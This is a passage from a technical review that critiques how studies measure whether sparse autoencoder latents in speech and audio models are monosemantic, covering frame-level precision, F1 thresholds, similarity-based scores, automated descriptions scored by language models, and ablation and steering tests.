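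Parra concluded that the latents were partially monosemantic based on each latent's average value per class rather than counts of active frames. The 762,438 frames came from TIMIT, a standard collection of recordings of read American English. Besides the affricate latents and the unselective ones described earlier, some latents had higher averages on stops than on vowels.

Class averages don't favour common classes, but they can make a latent look more selective than it is. Suppose affricates take up 1% of frames and stops 10%, and a latent averages 2 on affricates and 0.5 on stops. It looks like an affricate latent, yet over 100,000 frames its values add up to 2,000 on affricates and 5,000 on stops. If it takes similar values whenever it is active, most of its active frames are stops, so its precision for affricates is poor.

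Parra also examined only the latents with the highest variance, which probably biases the result the other way. If a latent has the value $a$ on a share $p$ of frames and is zero elsewhere, its variance is $a^2 p(1-p)$, which for a given $a$ rises with $p$ until $p$ reaches one half. The sample is therefore likely to include latents that respond to many sounds and miss those for one rare sound. I expect a random sample of active latents would look more selective, though nobody seems to have checked.

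### Whispering, laughter and other labelled sounds

Many labels for sounds and speaking styles apply to a whole recording, so the researcher counts recordings instead of frames. Aparin and colleagues searched for individual latents that could separate recordings with a given label from all others. Their reference set had 1,000 samples of read speech, expressive speech and everyday sounds. For each latent that was active on recordings with the label, they tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 between its lowest and highest value and computed the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

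$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The test kept a latent if its F1 exceeded 0.5 at any threshold. Latent 6106 in HuBERT's fourth layer reached an F1 of 0.6 for whispering. The test found latents for laughter in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper, and latents for sighs and sneezes in layers 1 to 7 of both models. It found no reliable latent for breathing or animal sounds.

An F1 of 0.6 is a modest score. Precision and recall could both be 0.6, the latent could be active only on whispering but miss 57% of it, or it could detect all whispering but be wrong 57% of the time it is active. Only the second case fits the claim that the latent is active on nothing else. The F1 threshold of 0.5 is also easier to pass for common labels. If a share $\pi$ of the recordings carries a label, a latent that is always active has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which reaches 0.5 when $\pi$ is one third.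 Whispering and laughter are presumably much rarer than that, so these latents probably do detect them, although not very well. Their scores may also be somewhat inflated, because each dictionary has 6,144 latents, each with many possible thresholds, and Aparin and colleagues do not describe checking the selected latents on a second set of recordings.

They suggest that breathing and animal sounds are spread over several latents. This may be right, but the labels could also be the problem. People breathe audibly between phrases, so many recordings labelled only as speech contain breaths. A latent that detected breaths perfectly would be active on these recordings too, so its measured precision would be low. "Animal sounds" covers both barking dogs and singing birds, and there is little reason to expect one latent for both. The same study's automatic descriptions included "birds chirping",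 so the missing latents may correspond to narrower concepts than the label.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) compares emotional speech with neutral speech for the same text and speaker, which helps prevent a latent for a particular voice or word from being mistaken for an emotion latent. The six highest-ranked latents for anger all had the maximum selectivity score of 1, meaning that they were active in the angry version and inactive in the neutral one. This shows high precision only for distinguishing angry speech from neutral speech. Angry speech and excited happy speech both tend to be loud and high-pitched, so a latent for loud voices could score 1 for either emotion when compared with neutral speech. Testing whether a latent represents anger would require comparing angry speech with speech expressing other emotions, ideally at the same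 loudness and pitch.

Even very broad labels can give misleading results. Aparin and colleagues sorted latents into speech, music and other sounds by how often they were active in each. In the frame-level analysis, they counted a latent as a speech latent if the share of speech frames on which it was active exceeded its share in the other domains by at least 4 percentage points. The proportion of speech latents in Whisper peaked at about 3.5%, in layer 7. But if /z/ takes up 3% of speech frames, a perfect latent for /z/ can't reach a difference of 4 points, even if it is never active on music. Since the average latent is active on only 0.8% of frames, the rule excludes most latents that respond to a single phoneme, and the low percentage is a poor measure of how many latents specialise in speech.

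Their other version counts a latent as active in a recording if it is active there at least once. Music latents then made up roughly 20% to 28% of the latents in Whisper, and speech latents at most about 13%. However, this count depends on the length of the recordings. A latent that is active on a random 0.1% of frames has a 78% chance of being active somewhere in a 30-second recording, but only a 22% chance in a 5-second one. This 56-point difference would pass even the stricter of their two thresholds, 50 points, although the latent has no preference for any domain. This version is therefore only fair if the domains have recordings of similar length.

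### Scores for a whole dictionary

A single latent usually isn't enough to capture accent, emotion and similar properties of a speaker. When Aparin and colleagues kept only the most informative latents and trained classifiers on the resulting reconstructions, 10 to 150 latents captured most of the information about a speaker's gender or whether a recording was noisy. Five-way classification of accents or emotions took 500 to 3,000. With so many latents involved, a natural alternative to computing precision and recall for every latent is to score the whole dictionary. Such scores are easier to compute but usually measure something different.

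*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* tested this on ten hours of singing by 20 professional singers. The study trained SAEs on HuBERT, WavLM, a music model and a general audio model, with sparsity from 75% to 99%. It used linear regression to predict standard acoustic measurements, such as pitch, loudness and resonances, from the latents. These predictions were mostly as accurate as those from the original activations, and got worse only at very high sparsity. Completeness, which is higher when fewer latents are needed to predict each property, kept rising with sparsity.

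The study notes that this is to be expected, because each latent must carry more when the same information passes through fewer active latents. Part of the advantage over the original activations may also come from the completeness formula, which gives a larger code a higher score even if the information is no more concentrated. Ten equally important coordinates get a completeness of 0.65 when there are 768 coordinates in total and 0.70 when there are 2,048. The published averages cover the ten best measurements, which the study chose separately for completeness and for prediction accuracy. A property could therefore be among the ten with the highest completeness even if the latents predict it badly.

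This result is also hard to read as evidence about monosemantic latents in speech, because the study averaged each recording's activations over time before training the SAEs. The latents therefore describe whole recordings, and a sound that lasts a tenth of a second barely affects the average. Averaging is reasonable for the study's purpose of analysing singing techniques such as vibrato, but it leaves frame-level precision undefined for these latents.

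*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* also works with averages over time. Neural codecs are networks that compress audio into discrete codes, and the codec study asked how easily one can tell British from American accents in four of them. Its measure is the change in the F1 score of a classifier when the SAE's code replaces the original vector:

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1(\text{sparse code}) - F_1(\text{original vector})$$

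The study treats values near zero as a sign of high interpretability. But $\Delta F_1$ measures whether the information is preserved, so the unreadable copying solution described earlier would score zero. $\Delta F_1$ also improves as more latents are allowed to be active, while completeness gets worse, so the two studies would rank two dictionaries differently for interpretability even on the same data.

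The comparison between codecs has a similar weakness. The number of active latents was a fixed share of each codec's vector length, so the strictest setting gave 52 for the codecs DAC and SpeechTokenizer, 26 for Mimi and only 7 for EnCodec. DAC and SpeechTokenizer came out as the most interpretable on this task. They may well be, but having more active latents could also explain the result.

The study also separates which latents are active from how strongly they are active. One classifier saw only the positions of the active latents. Another saw only their values, sorted from largest to smallest, without the latents they came from. For SpeechTokenizer, in the smallest dictionary at the strictest setting, using positions alone lowered F1 by 7.2 points relative to the original vector, and using values alone lowered it by 23.8. For DAC, the drops were 9.8 and 5.0 points. So in DAC, a classifier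 can recognise an accent fairly well without knowing which latents are active. This is hard to square with particular latents standing for particular accents, and the study calls the latents monosemantic without testing whether they are. The sorted values might instead reflect loudness or recording quality. The data combine 11 collections, and if these differ in both accents and recording conditions, a classifier could use the recording conditions to predict the accent.

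Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, used frames rather than averages and found that phone recognition and speaker identification work best at different levels of sparsity. They trained TopK SAEs on WavLM. With 4,608 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 256 reduced the phone recognition error rate from 6.5% to 4.7%, but also reduced speaker identification accuracy from 58.1% to 53.3%. A dictionary whose $k$ was chosen to give good phoneme latents may therefore be a poor choice for studying voices.

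To explain the difference, Peng and colleagues estimated how much information the on/off states of the latents carry about a label $y$. For a single latent, this mutual information is

$$I(z_j; y) = H(z_j) - H(z_j \mid y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about whether the latent is on. They add this up over all latents, on the assumption that the latents are independent. The measure is useful for finding out whether a code contains phonetic information, but it would be a bad measure of monosemanticity. If /s/ takes up 6.2% of frames, a perfect /s/ latent carries 0.34 bits of information about the phoneme. A latent that is on for half of all frames, namely all those with voiced phonemes, carries a full bit, although it responds to dozens of different sounds.

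Researchers use similar scores for speaker models, which often turn an entire recording into a single vector. *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings* (2025) trained an SAE on such vectors and describes its latents as "mono-semantic", each corresponding to one meaningful characteristic of the recordings. This is difficult to establish with labels that apply to whole recordings. If each person recorded in a different room with a different microphone, a latent for the room has the same precision and recall as a latent for the voice. Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026), in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, compared several scores across three kinds of SAE. They favour MI-DCI because it agreed best with a separate measure tied to a speaker task. They also found that making the latents' directions orthogonal worked about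 as well as making the code sparse, so sparsity may not be the only way to make speaker representations interpretable.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, made the broadest comparison, covering seven audio models. In CLAP-HTSAT, a model trained to match sounds with written descriptions, about eight latents on average carried the evidence for a label. In speech models, the evidence was spread over larger and more polysemantic sets, which fits the results on accents and emotions. But the count of eight measures completeness, and each of those latents could still serve several labels. Because of its training, CLAP-HTSAT is also probably better suited to labels that describe sounds than a model trained to transcribe speech.

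Batra and colleagues also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding the current ones. These predictions explained up to 99.8% of the variance, but in Whisper-S the researchers found no connections between layers that were specific to one class. Across all the layer transitions they examined, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was only 0.123, which means that a linear fit on one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The correlation may differ for ordinary SAEs.

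In their experiments with corrupted audio, Whisper-S's overall representation kept nearly the same direction, but the latents that its classifier relied on stopped being active. Nearly all the phoneme tests above used clean read speech, so a latent with high recall for /s/ in an audiobook may miss many instances in a noisy street.

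## Scoring latents by the similarity and the description of the clips that activate them

All the tests described so far need labelled recordings, so they can't identify a latent for a sound that nobody has labelled. The alternative is to start from the latent, collect the clips that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Some studies use a second model to measure how similar the clips are. Others have a model describe the clips, then check whether the description also fits clips the model wasn't given.

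### A similarity score for images

The similarity score that audio researchers use comes from work on images. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used a separate image model, DINOv2, to turn each image into a vector, and took the cosine between two vectors as the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$. They then rescaled each latent's activations so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its rescaled activations $\tilde a$:

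$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight. With that formula, a latent that is active on few images would always score near 0. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so the researchers presumably divided by the total weight.

They checked the score against human judgement. For each of 1,000 pairs of units (latents or neurons), annotators saw the 16 images that most activated each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score on 79% of pairs. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they were far apart. This is good evidence that the score measures what people mean by similar images. The test doesn't cover weaker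 activations, because annotators saw only the strongest examples.

In dictionaries 64 times as wide as the layer, the best latent scored 1.00 at every layer tested, but the average was between 0.03 and 0.18, so the best latents aren't typical. Some extreme scores also depend on very few images. The average similarity of $k$ equally weighted images can't fall below $-1/(k-1)$, because the squared length of the sum of their vectors can't be negative. The lowest score in these dictionaries was −0.14, which is only possible if the latent's weight is concentrated on about eight images or fewer. A score of 1.00 could come from two near-identical photographs.

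The score also depends on which second model measures similarity. CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 when Pach and colleagues used DINOv2, and 0.48 when they used a smaller version of CLIP. A neuron's activation is rarely zero, so after rescaling it has a middling value on most images, and the neuron's score is close to the average similarity of all image pairs, which differs between models. A score of 0.5 would therefore be excellent with DINOv2 but barely above the neurons' own score with the smaller CLIP.

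### Audio Retrieve and Describe

Faisal and colleagues adapted this idea to sound in a method called Audio Retrieve and Describe. They studied Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a language model that takes audio input, and trained TopK SAEs with $k = 250$ on the outputs of layers 5, 16 and 26. The 118,356 training clips were mostly captioned everyday sounds but included about 10,000 clips of acted emotional speech. They picked each latent's examples from these same clips.

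A clip contains many tokens (the model's time steps), so the researchers needed one number for how strongly a latent is active in the whole clip. They multiplied its mean activation $\mu$ over the clip's $T$ tokens by the share $c$ of tokens on which it is active:

$$r = \mu \cdot c, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[z_t > 0]$$

They include $c$ because a brief burst of high activation can raise the mean without the latent being active for most of the clip. If the latent's average value while active is $a$, then $\mu = ac$ and $r = ac^2$, since the mean already depends on $c$. For a latent active only during a one-second sneeze, $r$ is $0.25a$ in a two-second clip but $0.01a$ in a ten-second clip. The score therefore favours sustained sounds and clips with little else in them, so it suits a latent for rain much better than one for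 [b].

For each latent, they took the four clips with the highest $r$ and the four with the lowest. They turned each clip into a vector with CLAP, a model that matches sounds with written descriptions. Let $E_H$ be the average cosine similarity over the pairs of top clips, and $E_L$ the same for the bottom clips. The monosemanticity score is the difference between them, divided by the pooled spread:

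$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_L^2}{2}}$$

Here $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_L$ measure the variability within each set, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Unlike the image score, $m$ has no upper limit. If the top clips have an average similarity of 0.8 and the bottom clips 0.2, the score is 12 when $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_L$ are both 0.05, and 4 when both are 0.15.

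They kept the 5,000 latents with the highest scores and named them automatically. An audio model wrote a caption for each of the four top clips, and the language model Llama-3-70B summarised what the captions had in common. To evaluate the names, they compared them with the labels of FSD50k, a public collection of sound recordings. For layer 26, they report the following results:

| How the clips were chosen | Highest monosemanticity score | F1 of the names |
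|---|---|---|
| Neurons instead of latents | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| Random clips | 2.13 | 0.15 |
| Mean activation only | 4.76 | 0.42 |
| Share of active tokens only | 5.28 | 0.45 |
| Product of the two | 9.33 | 0.60 |

The F1 in this table measures how well the generated names match the FSD50k labels. Each name could match at most one label, and a match counted if CLAP gave the two texts a similarity above 0.7. Precision (0.55 for the full method) is the share of names with a match, and recall (0.65) is the share of labels with one. Neither depends on how often a latent is active on the sound it is named after, so the F1 does not measure how well the latent detects that sound. Because matching is one-to-one, precision times the number of names equals recall times the number of labels. If the figures cover the whole test set at once, the method produced about 1.2 names per label, and the neurons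 about four. Faisal and colleagues do not explain how 5,000 latents became so few names, or why the neurons had more. Having more names by itself lowers the neurons' precision.

Expert listeners tested the names more directly. They listened to the top clips for 50 randomly selected concepts, wrote their own labels, and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.29 for latents and 2.13 for neurons. The experts' labels were also closer to the automatic ones for latents (CLAP similarity of 0.84) than for neurons (0.47). The naming procedure clearly works for the clips it is given, but the experts heard those same clips, so their ratings aren't evidence of whether a latent called "dog barking" is also active on slamming doors.

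In a steering experiment, Faisal and colleagues set latents linked to an emotion or gender to a fixed value and counted how often the model's answer changed to the target, as judged by Llama-3-70B. The answer changed from neutral to happy in 75% of cases, from sad to happy in 68%, from happy to angry in 47% and from female to male in 61%. When they steered neurons instead, the rates were between 4% and 13%. Faisal and colleagues suggest that the low rate for anger is due to the small number of angry recordings. The latents evidently influence the model's answers about these properties. Showing that each latent affects only one property would also require checking that answers about gender stay the same when an emotion latent changes, and Faisal and colleagues don't report this check.

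### How far the audio score can be trusted

The scores of 9.33 and 1.14 are maxima, and 2.13 probably is too. Random clips should on average be about as similar to each other as the bottom clips are, so a typical latent with random clips should score near 0. The best one reached 2.13, which suggests how much luck can contribute when there are thousands of latents. A maximum of 9.33 is well above this, so at least one latent has unusually similar top clips. But the paper gives no average or distribution, and the image results show how far the best latent can be from the average.

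Each score is also based on little data. Four clips make six pairs, and each clip appears in three of them, so one odd clip affects half the similarities. The spread in the denominator comes from the same few clips, so among thousands of latents, the highest score will tend to go to one whose spread happens to be very small. The choice of bottom clips is also partly arbitrary, because a selective latent is inactive in many clips, which all tie at $r = 0$.

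The comparison with neurons is unfair for a different reason. Neurons can take negative values, which the formula for $r$ wasn't designed to handle. A clip in which a neuron stays at −2 throughout gets $r = 0$, because the share of tokens above zero is 0. A clip in which it alternates between −4 and 1 gets $-1.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$ and ranks lower, although the neuron was more consistently negative in the first clip. The best neuron scored below the best result for random clips, which suggests that $r$ ranks clips poorly for neurons. A better baseline would rank the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and a comparison with an untrained dictionary would also be useful.

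For speech, CLAP is the biggest problem. Its embeddings determine which clips count as similar, and training on captions is unlikely to teach it to distinguish a sentence full of [b] sounds from one full of [s] sounds, since both would have a caption like "a woman speaks". A latent for [b] and a latent for women's voices could then get the same score. The opposite error is also likely. A latent for high pitch might have a violin, a whistling kettle and a small child among its top clips, which CLAP would place far apart even though the latent responds to a single property. Faisal and colleagues used CLAP both to select latents and to match names to labels. A latent that CLAP represents badly will probably be dropped before anyone listens to it.

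The paper's figures for different layers are inconsistent too. The main results give maximum scores of 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33 for layers 5, 16 and 26. A later comparison of dictionary sizes gives the same three scores for layer 26 alone, with dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as wide as the layer. At the standard width of 8 times, it gives 7.01 for layer 5 and 7.85 for layer 16. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers into the main table. If so, the score for layer 26 at the standard width is 9.31 instead of 9.33, a negligible change, but the difference between early and late layers is much larger than in the main results.

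### A score without a second model

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that similarity scores depend strongly on the second model. The average cosine between two images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, and the monosemanticity scores from these models followed the same order. A high average cosine means that the vectors point in roughly the same direction, so any set of images gets a high similarity score.

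Their alternative compares two inputs by the latents that are active on them. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents that exceed their mean training activation on input $n$. The similarity of two inputs is a version of an index that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977:

$$\mathrm{TI}(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta|B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, as in their experiments, this is the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either input. If two inputs have 50 active latents each and share 20, their similarity is $20/80 = 0.25$. A latent's Tversky score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of inputs on which it is active. Because a sparse latent's mean activation is close to zero, weakly activating inputs count nearly as much as strong ones, which is an advantage over using only the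 top examples.

Filus and Pokuciński tested the Tversky score on images of 100 kinds of objects. When they measured similarity with DINOv3, its correlation with the earlier score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 dictionaries. With CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. They also removed the latents that a classifier relied on most for one kind of object. The classifier lost more accuracy on that kind when the dictionary had a higher average Tversky score, and this relationship was about as strong as for the earlier score. Because the relationship is between dictionaries, it is weak evidence that the score is reliable for any single latent.

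They haven't tested the score on sound, and it may not carry over. They justify it on the grounds that related things tend to appear together, so a latent for birds' wings will usually be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers. But in speech, many properties vary independently. Pitch can rise on any vowel, in any voice and with any background noise, so a perfect latent for rising pitch would be active alongside very different sets of latents and get a low score. A latent that is only active in one recording would score highly, because neighbouring frames share most of their latents. Before comparing scores in speech, one should also subtract the similarity between random frames. If 10 of the 50 active latents are the same in every frame, any two frames have a similarity of at least $10/90 = 0.11$.

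### Describing a latent and testing the description

Auto-interpretation describes what the clips have in common, which similarity scores do not. A model writes a description, which is then tested on other examples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies two main versions in work on language models. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4 reads the description and predicts how active the latent will be on new text. In Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, a model only has to judge which examples fit the description, which made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

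Koriagin and colleagues adapted the cheaper version to CosyVoice3's language model, where a latent can be active on text, speech or both. They called a latent an audio latent if at least 80% of the 20 positions where it was most active were speech positions, a text latent if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise. The evidence for a text position was the surrounding text with the active token marked, and the evidence for a speech position was a one-second clip centred on the active token.

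Gemini 3.0 Pro received the five strongest examples of a latent and wrote a one-sentence label. It then received lower-ranked examples of the same latent, shuffled with examples from other latents, and rated from 0 to 10 how well each fitted the label. The researchers summarised the ratings as AUROC, the probability that a random example of the latent gets a higher rating than a random example from another latent. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

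At layer 20, they scored all 668 mixed latents and a sample of the same size from each of the other two groups. AUROC was 0.921 for text latents, 0.653 for audio latents and 0.558 for mixed latents. The order was the same at the other layers they scored, where AUROC was 0.90 to 0.94 for text latents, 0.65 to 0.72 for audio latents and 0.53 to 0.69 for mixed latents.

Some individual audio latents did much better than this. Latents labelled as the consonant /k/ and the sequence /ing/ had a perfect AUROC of 1, as did one labelled "Screaming, shouting, and heavy breathing". A latent for laughter reached only 0.75. If 0.653 is an average over latents, most audio latents could have mediocre labels, or 30% could have perfect labels while the other 70% are no better than chance, since $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. A histogram of the scores would distinguish these cases. The scores of individual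 latents are also imprecise. Several examples have an accuracy of 0.917, which corresponds to a single mistake in a group of six.

The high score for text latents also needs caution. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored scoring data for a small language model, GPT-2, in which a scorer judges whether marked words fit a description. In the active examples, the latent's peak was always the ninth of 17 tokens, while the marks in inactive examples were placed at random. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, whatever the description, was right on almost every item. This shortcut shouldn't work on CosyVoice3, because the examples from other latents are also centred on or marked at a peak. But those examples are often easy to tell apart from the latent's own. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that their test of whether a label is specific doesn't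 compare it against similar latents. The /k/ latent may therefore have earned its perfect score without being distinguished from a latent for /g/.

### Why audio latents score lower

One explanation for the gap between text and audio is that audio latents really are less monosemantic. A test that doesn't involve Gemini provides some evidence for this. Koriagin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise laughter, emotions and accents, first from all the latents and then from only the most important one. At layer 20, all latents together separated laughter from neutral speech perfectly, but the best single latent had an AUROC of only 0.695. The best single latents averaged 0.887 for emotions and 0.789 for accents.

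Koriagin and colleagues call this a test of monosemanticity, but it mostly measures whether one latent is enough to detect the concept, which is closer to recall or completeness. The classifiers also used only the last token of each recording, when the laugh may already be over. At layer 16 the best laughter latent reached 0.929, so the low figure doesn't apply to every layer.

The describing model may also be bad at recognising what the clips share. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) maps latents to acoustic properties instead, partly because audio models could not yet describe latents as reliably as language models describe text latents. If Gemini can't detect that five clips all have an /f/ in the middle, it will write a vague label such as "a woman speaking calmly", which fits the clips from many other latents equally well. The AUROC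 would then be low even for a perfect /f/ latent.

The one-second clips also make the task harder. A speech token in CosyVoice3 lasts 40 ms, so it takes up only 4% of the clip. Fluent speech has roughly 12 phonemes a second, so if 3% of phonemes are /k/, a clip from an unrelated latent has about a 31% chance ($1 - 0.97^{12}$) of containing at least one /k/. The prompt to Gemini specifies that the relevant moment is near the middle, but this is much less precise than a mark around a word. Part of the advantage of text latents may come from this more precise marking.

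Mixed latents are also at a disadvantage because the scorer has to rate text and sound on the same scale. If it generally rates text higher than clips, some clips that fit the label will rank below text that doesn't. Koriagin and colleagues think many mixed latents are polysemantic, which is plausible, but they also found monosemantic ones, such as one for the word "middle" in both text and speech.

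An experiment by Aparin and colleagues shows that a description can fail even when the latent is selective. They took the recordings that most activated a latent in HuBERT or Whisper, extracted every frame where the latent's value was above 0.1, and joined the frames into two-second clips. A captioning model described each clip, and GPT-4o mini merged the captions into one label. The method worked well for sounds such as "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing", but a latent that was active on the sound "ba" got the label "a man is speaking". The researchers attribute this to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds.

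The editing probably contributed. A two-second piece holds 100 frames, so if a vowel lasts five frames, the piece consists of 20 fragments from different places, possibly in different voices. Even a phonetician would have trouble with such a recording. Aparin and colleagues report that for a latent responding to the vowel "A", the captioning model could mistake the edited audio for a conversation between several people.

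The "ba" latent is only one case, and Gemini 3.0 Pro is much more capable than the captioner. It did label latents for /k/ and /ing/. Still, the case shows that a low score doesn't prove a latent is polysemantic. Poor recognition of speech sounds probably explains a good part of the gap between 0.921 and 0.653, though nobody has measured how much.

This would be easy to measure. Forced alignment can supply one-second clips with a known phoneme in the middle, and the scorer could rate them against the correct phoneme name. If it reached an AUROC of only 0.7 with perfect labels and examples, 0.653 would be close to the best that a phoneme latent could achieve. If it reached 0.95, the low score would be due to the latents or their labels.

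The audio score may also be too high. Koriagin and colleagues point out that the same model writes and scores the labels, so it could make the same mistake in both steps. If Gemini mistakes sharp breaths for laughter, it will label a breath latent "laughter" and then give high ratings to other sharp breaths, producing an excellent AUROC for a wrong label. They recommend human evaluation and using a different model as scorer, but have done neither. Because the score may be off in either direction, 0.653 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well one-sentence descriptions fit these latents.

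### What the strongest examples leave out

All the audio tests in this section start from a latent's strongest examples, which are a tiny share of its activity. Faisal and colleagues used four clips out of 118,356. In the CosyVoice3 dictionary, 50 of 16,384 latents are active per token, so the average latent is active about 3,000 times in a million tokens, and its 20 strongest positions are the top 0.7%. The "lower-ranked" examples used to test the labels were still among these 20, so even a perfect AUROC would not show whether the labels fit the other 99%.

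Most of a latent's activations are usually much weaker than those in the top examples. If a latent's 3,000 positive values follow an exponential distribution, the highest will be about eight times the mean, and fewer than 2% will exceed half the highest value. This matters because latents tend to be less selective at low values, as Bricken and colleagues found with their Arabic latent.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measured this effect in language models. In one test, a judge sees several examples that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. This was easiest when the examples came from the top tenth of the latent's activations and harder for lower tenths. A second test, based on the similarity of text embeddings, gave the same pattern. The study also compared the embedding scores with the accuracy of written descriptions. Across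 56 latents, the correlation was 0.58, so either measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. A high similarity score therefore doesn't replace checking a description, even for text, where the models perform best.

Adding weak activations to the evidence creates a different problem. Aparin and colleagues included every frame with an activation above 0.1, and most of their labels were about speech. They suspect that small, frequent activations on the mostly spoken test data outweighed rarer responses to music and other sounds. It would be better to draw examples from each tenth of a latent's activations and score each tenth separately, as the text study did. Separate scores could show that a latent detects laughter reliably above some activation value but poorly below it, which is more useful than a single score.

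## Testing latents by removing or amplifying them

A latent can match a label or description perfectly and still have no effect on the speech model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent's value while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### Changing a latent step by step

At a chosen layer, the SAE encodes the activation $h$ of each frame as a code $z$. The researcher changes one or more entries of $z$, and the decoder turns the edited code into a new activation that replaces $h$. The remaining layers run as usual. Ablation means setting latents to zero, and steering means raising or lowering them to change the output in a chosen way.

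Because the decoder only adds up directions, changing latent $j$ from $z_j$ to $z'_j$ shifts the reconstruction along that latent's decoder direction $w_j$ and nowhere else:

$$\hat h' = \hat h + (z'_j - z_j)\, w_j$$

In ablation, the shift is $-z_j w_j$, which is zero in every frame where the latent is inactive. Most steering adds a fixed amount $\delta$ in every frame, so the shift is $\delta w_j$ whether or not the latent was active. Additive steering therefore tests the decoder direction. It reveals almost nothing about which sounds activate the latent, because that depends on the encoder.

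Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. At layer 20 of CosyVoice3, this is nearly a fifth of the variance, even when no latent is changed. A fair baseline is therefore the model running on unchanged reconstructions. Alternatively, one can keep the original activation, including the part the SAE missed, and add only the change in the reconstruction caused by editing the latent.

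If a latent affects only one concept, ablating it should weaken that concept and amplifying it should strengthen it, without changing the rest of the output. A proper test of a laughter latent would measure the words, the voice and the speaking rate as well as the laughter. A latent can fail such a test without being polysemantic, because some properties are hard to change separately. For example, people usually raise their pitch when they speak louder.

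Changing many latents at once doesn't show what each one does. If changing a hundred latents together produces an effect, five of them might cause all of it, or each might contribute a little while also disturbing something else.

### Removing latents until a classifier fails

Aparin and colleagues tried to erase the spoken letter "A" from HuBERT's last layer, using AVLetters2, a set of recordings of five speakers reading letters. They ranked the latents by how well they distinguished "A" from the other vowel letters and deleted them in that order, retraining a classifier on the remaining latents after each deletion. "A" was almost completely erased after they deleted 1,152 of the 6,144 latents, or 19%. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the latents, about 1,660, were deleted. Erasing a speaker's accent required deleting about 2,000 latents.

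These numbers are far higher than the one or two latents that were enough to recognise a vowel letter, or the 10 to 150 that captured most of the information about a speaker's gender. Erasure takes more latents because it has to remove every source of the information, even when one good source is enough for detection.

Aparin and colleagues offer two explanations for the high numbers, redundancy and distributed coding, which have different implications for single latents. If the code is redundant, many latents each carry enough information to recognise "A". They might respond to different parts of the vowel or to different voices. Each could have high precision for "A", yet ablating any one would have little effect because the others remain.

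If the code for a letter is distributed, no single latent represents that letter, and each carries only a little of the information about it. Suppose 1,000 independent latents each have an average value on "A" that is 0.1 standard deviations higher than on other letters. A single latent then separates "A" from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing, but all 1,000 together reach 0.99. Removing 900 of them still leaves an AUROC of 0.76.

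One or two latents are enough to recognise a vowel, so at least the highest-ranked latents must be individually informative. The purely distributed explanation therefore can't be right for vowels. It could still hold for lower-ranked latents, and for accents, which take hundreds of latents to detect. A classifier trained on the 500th latent alone would help settle the question. If it recognised "A" well, the code would be highly redundant.

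The count of 1,152 also depends heavily on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which penalises large weights and so discourages the classifier from combining many weak cues, it could no longer detect "A" and the other vowels after only 160 to 400 latents were deleted. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without regularisation because it is better at detecting any remaining information. But it had more latents than training recordings, so many different sets of weights could fit the training data perfectly, and they report that it converged poorly. This makes the true number quite uncertain. The percentages are also hard to interpret because more than half of the SAE's training audio was music and other non-speech sounds. If many of the 6,144 latents are never active on spoken letters, 1,152 is a much larger share of the latents that are.

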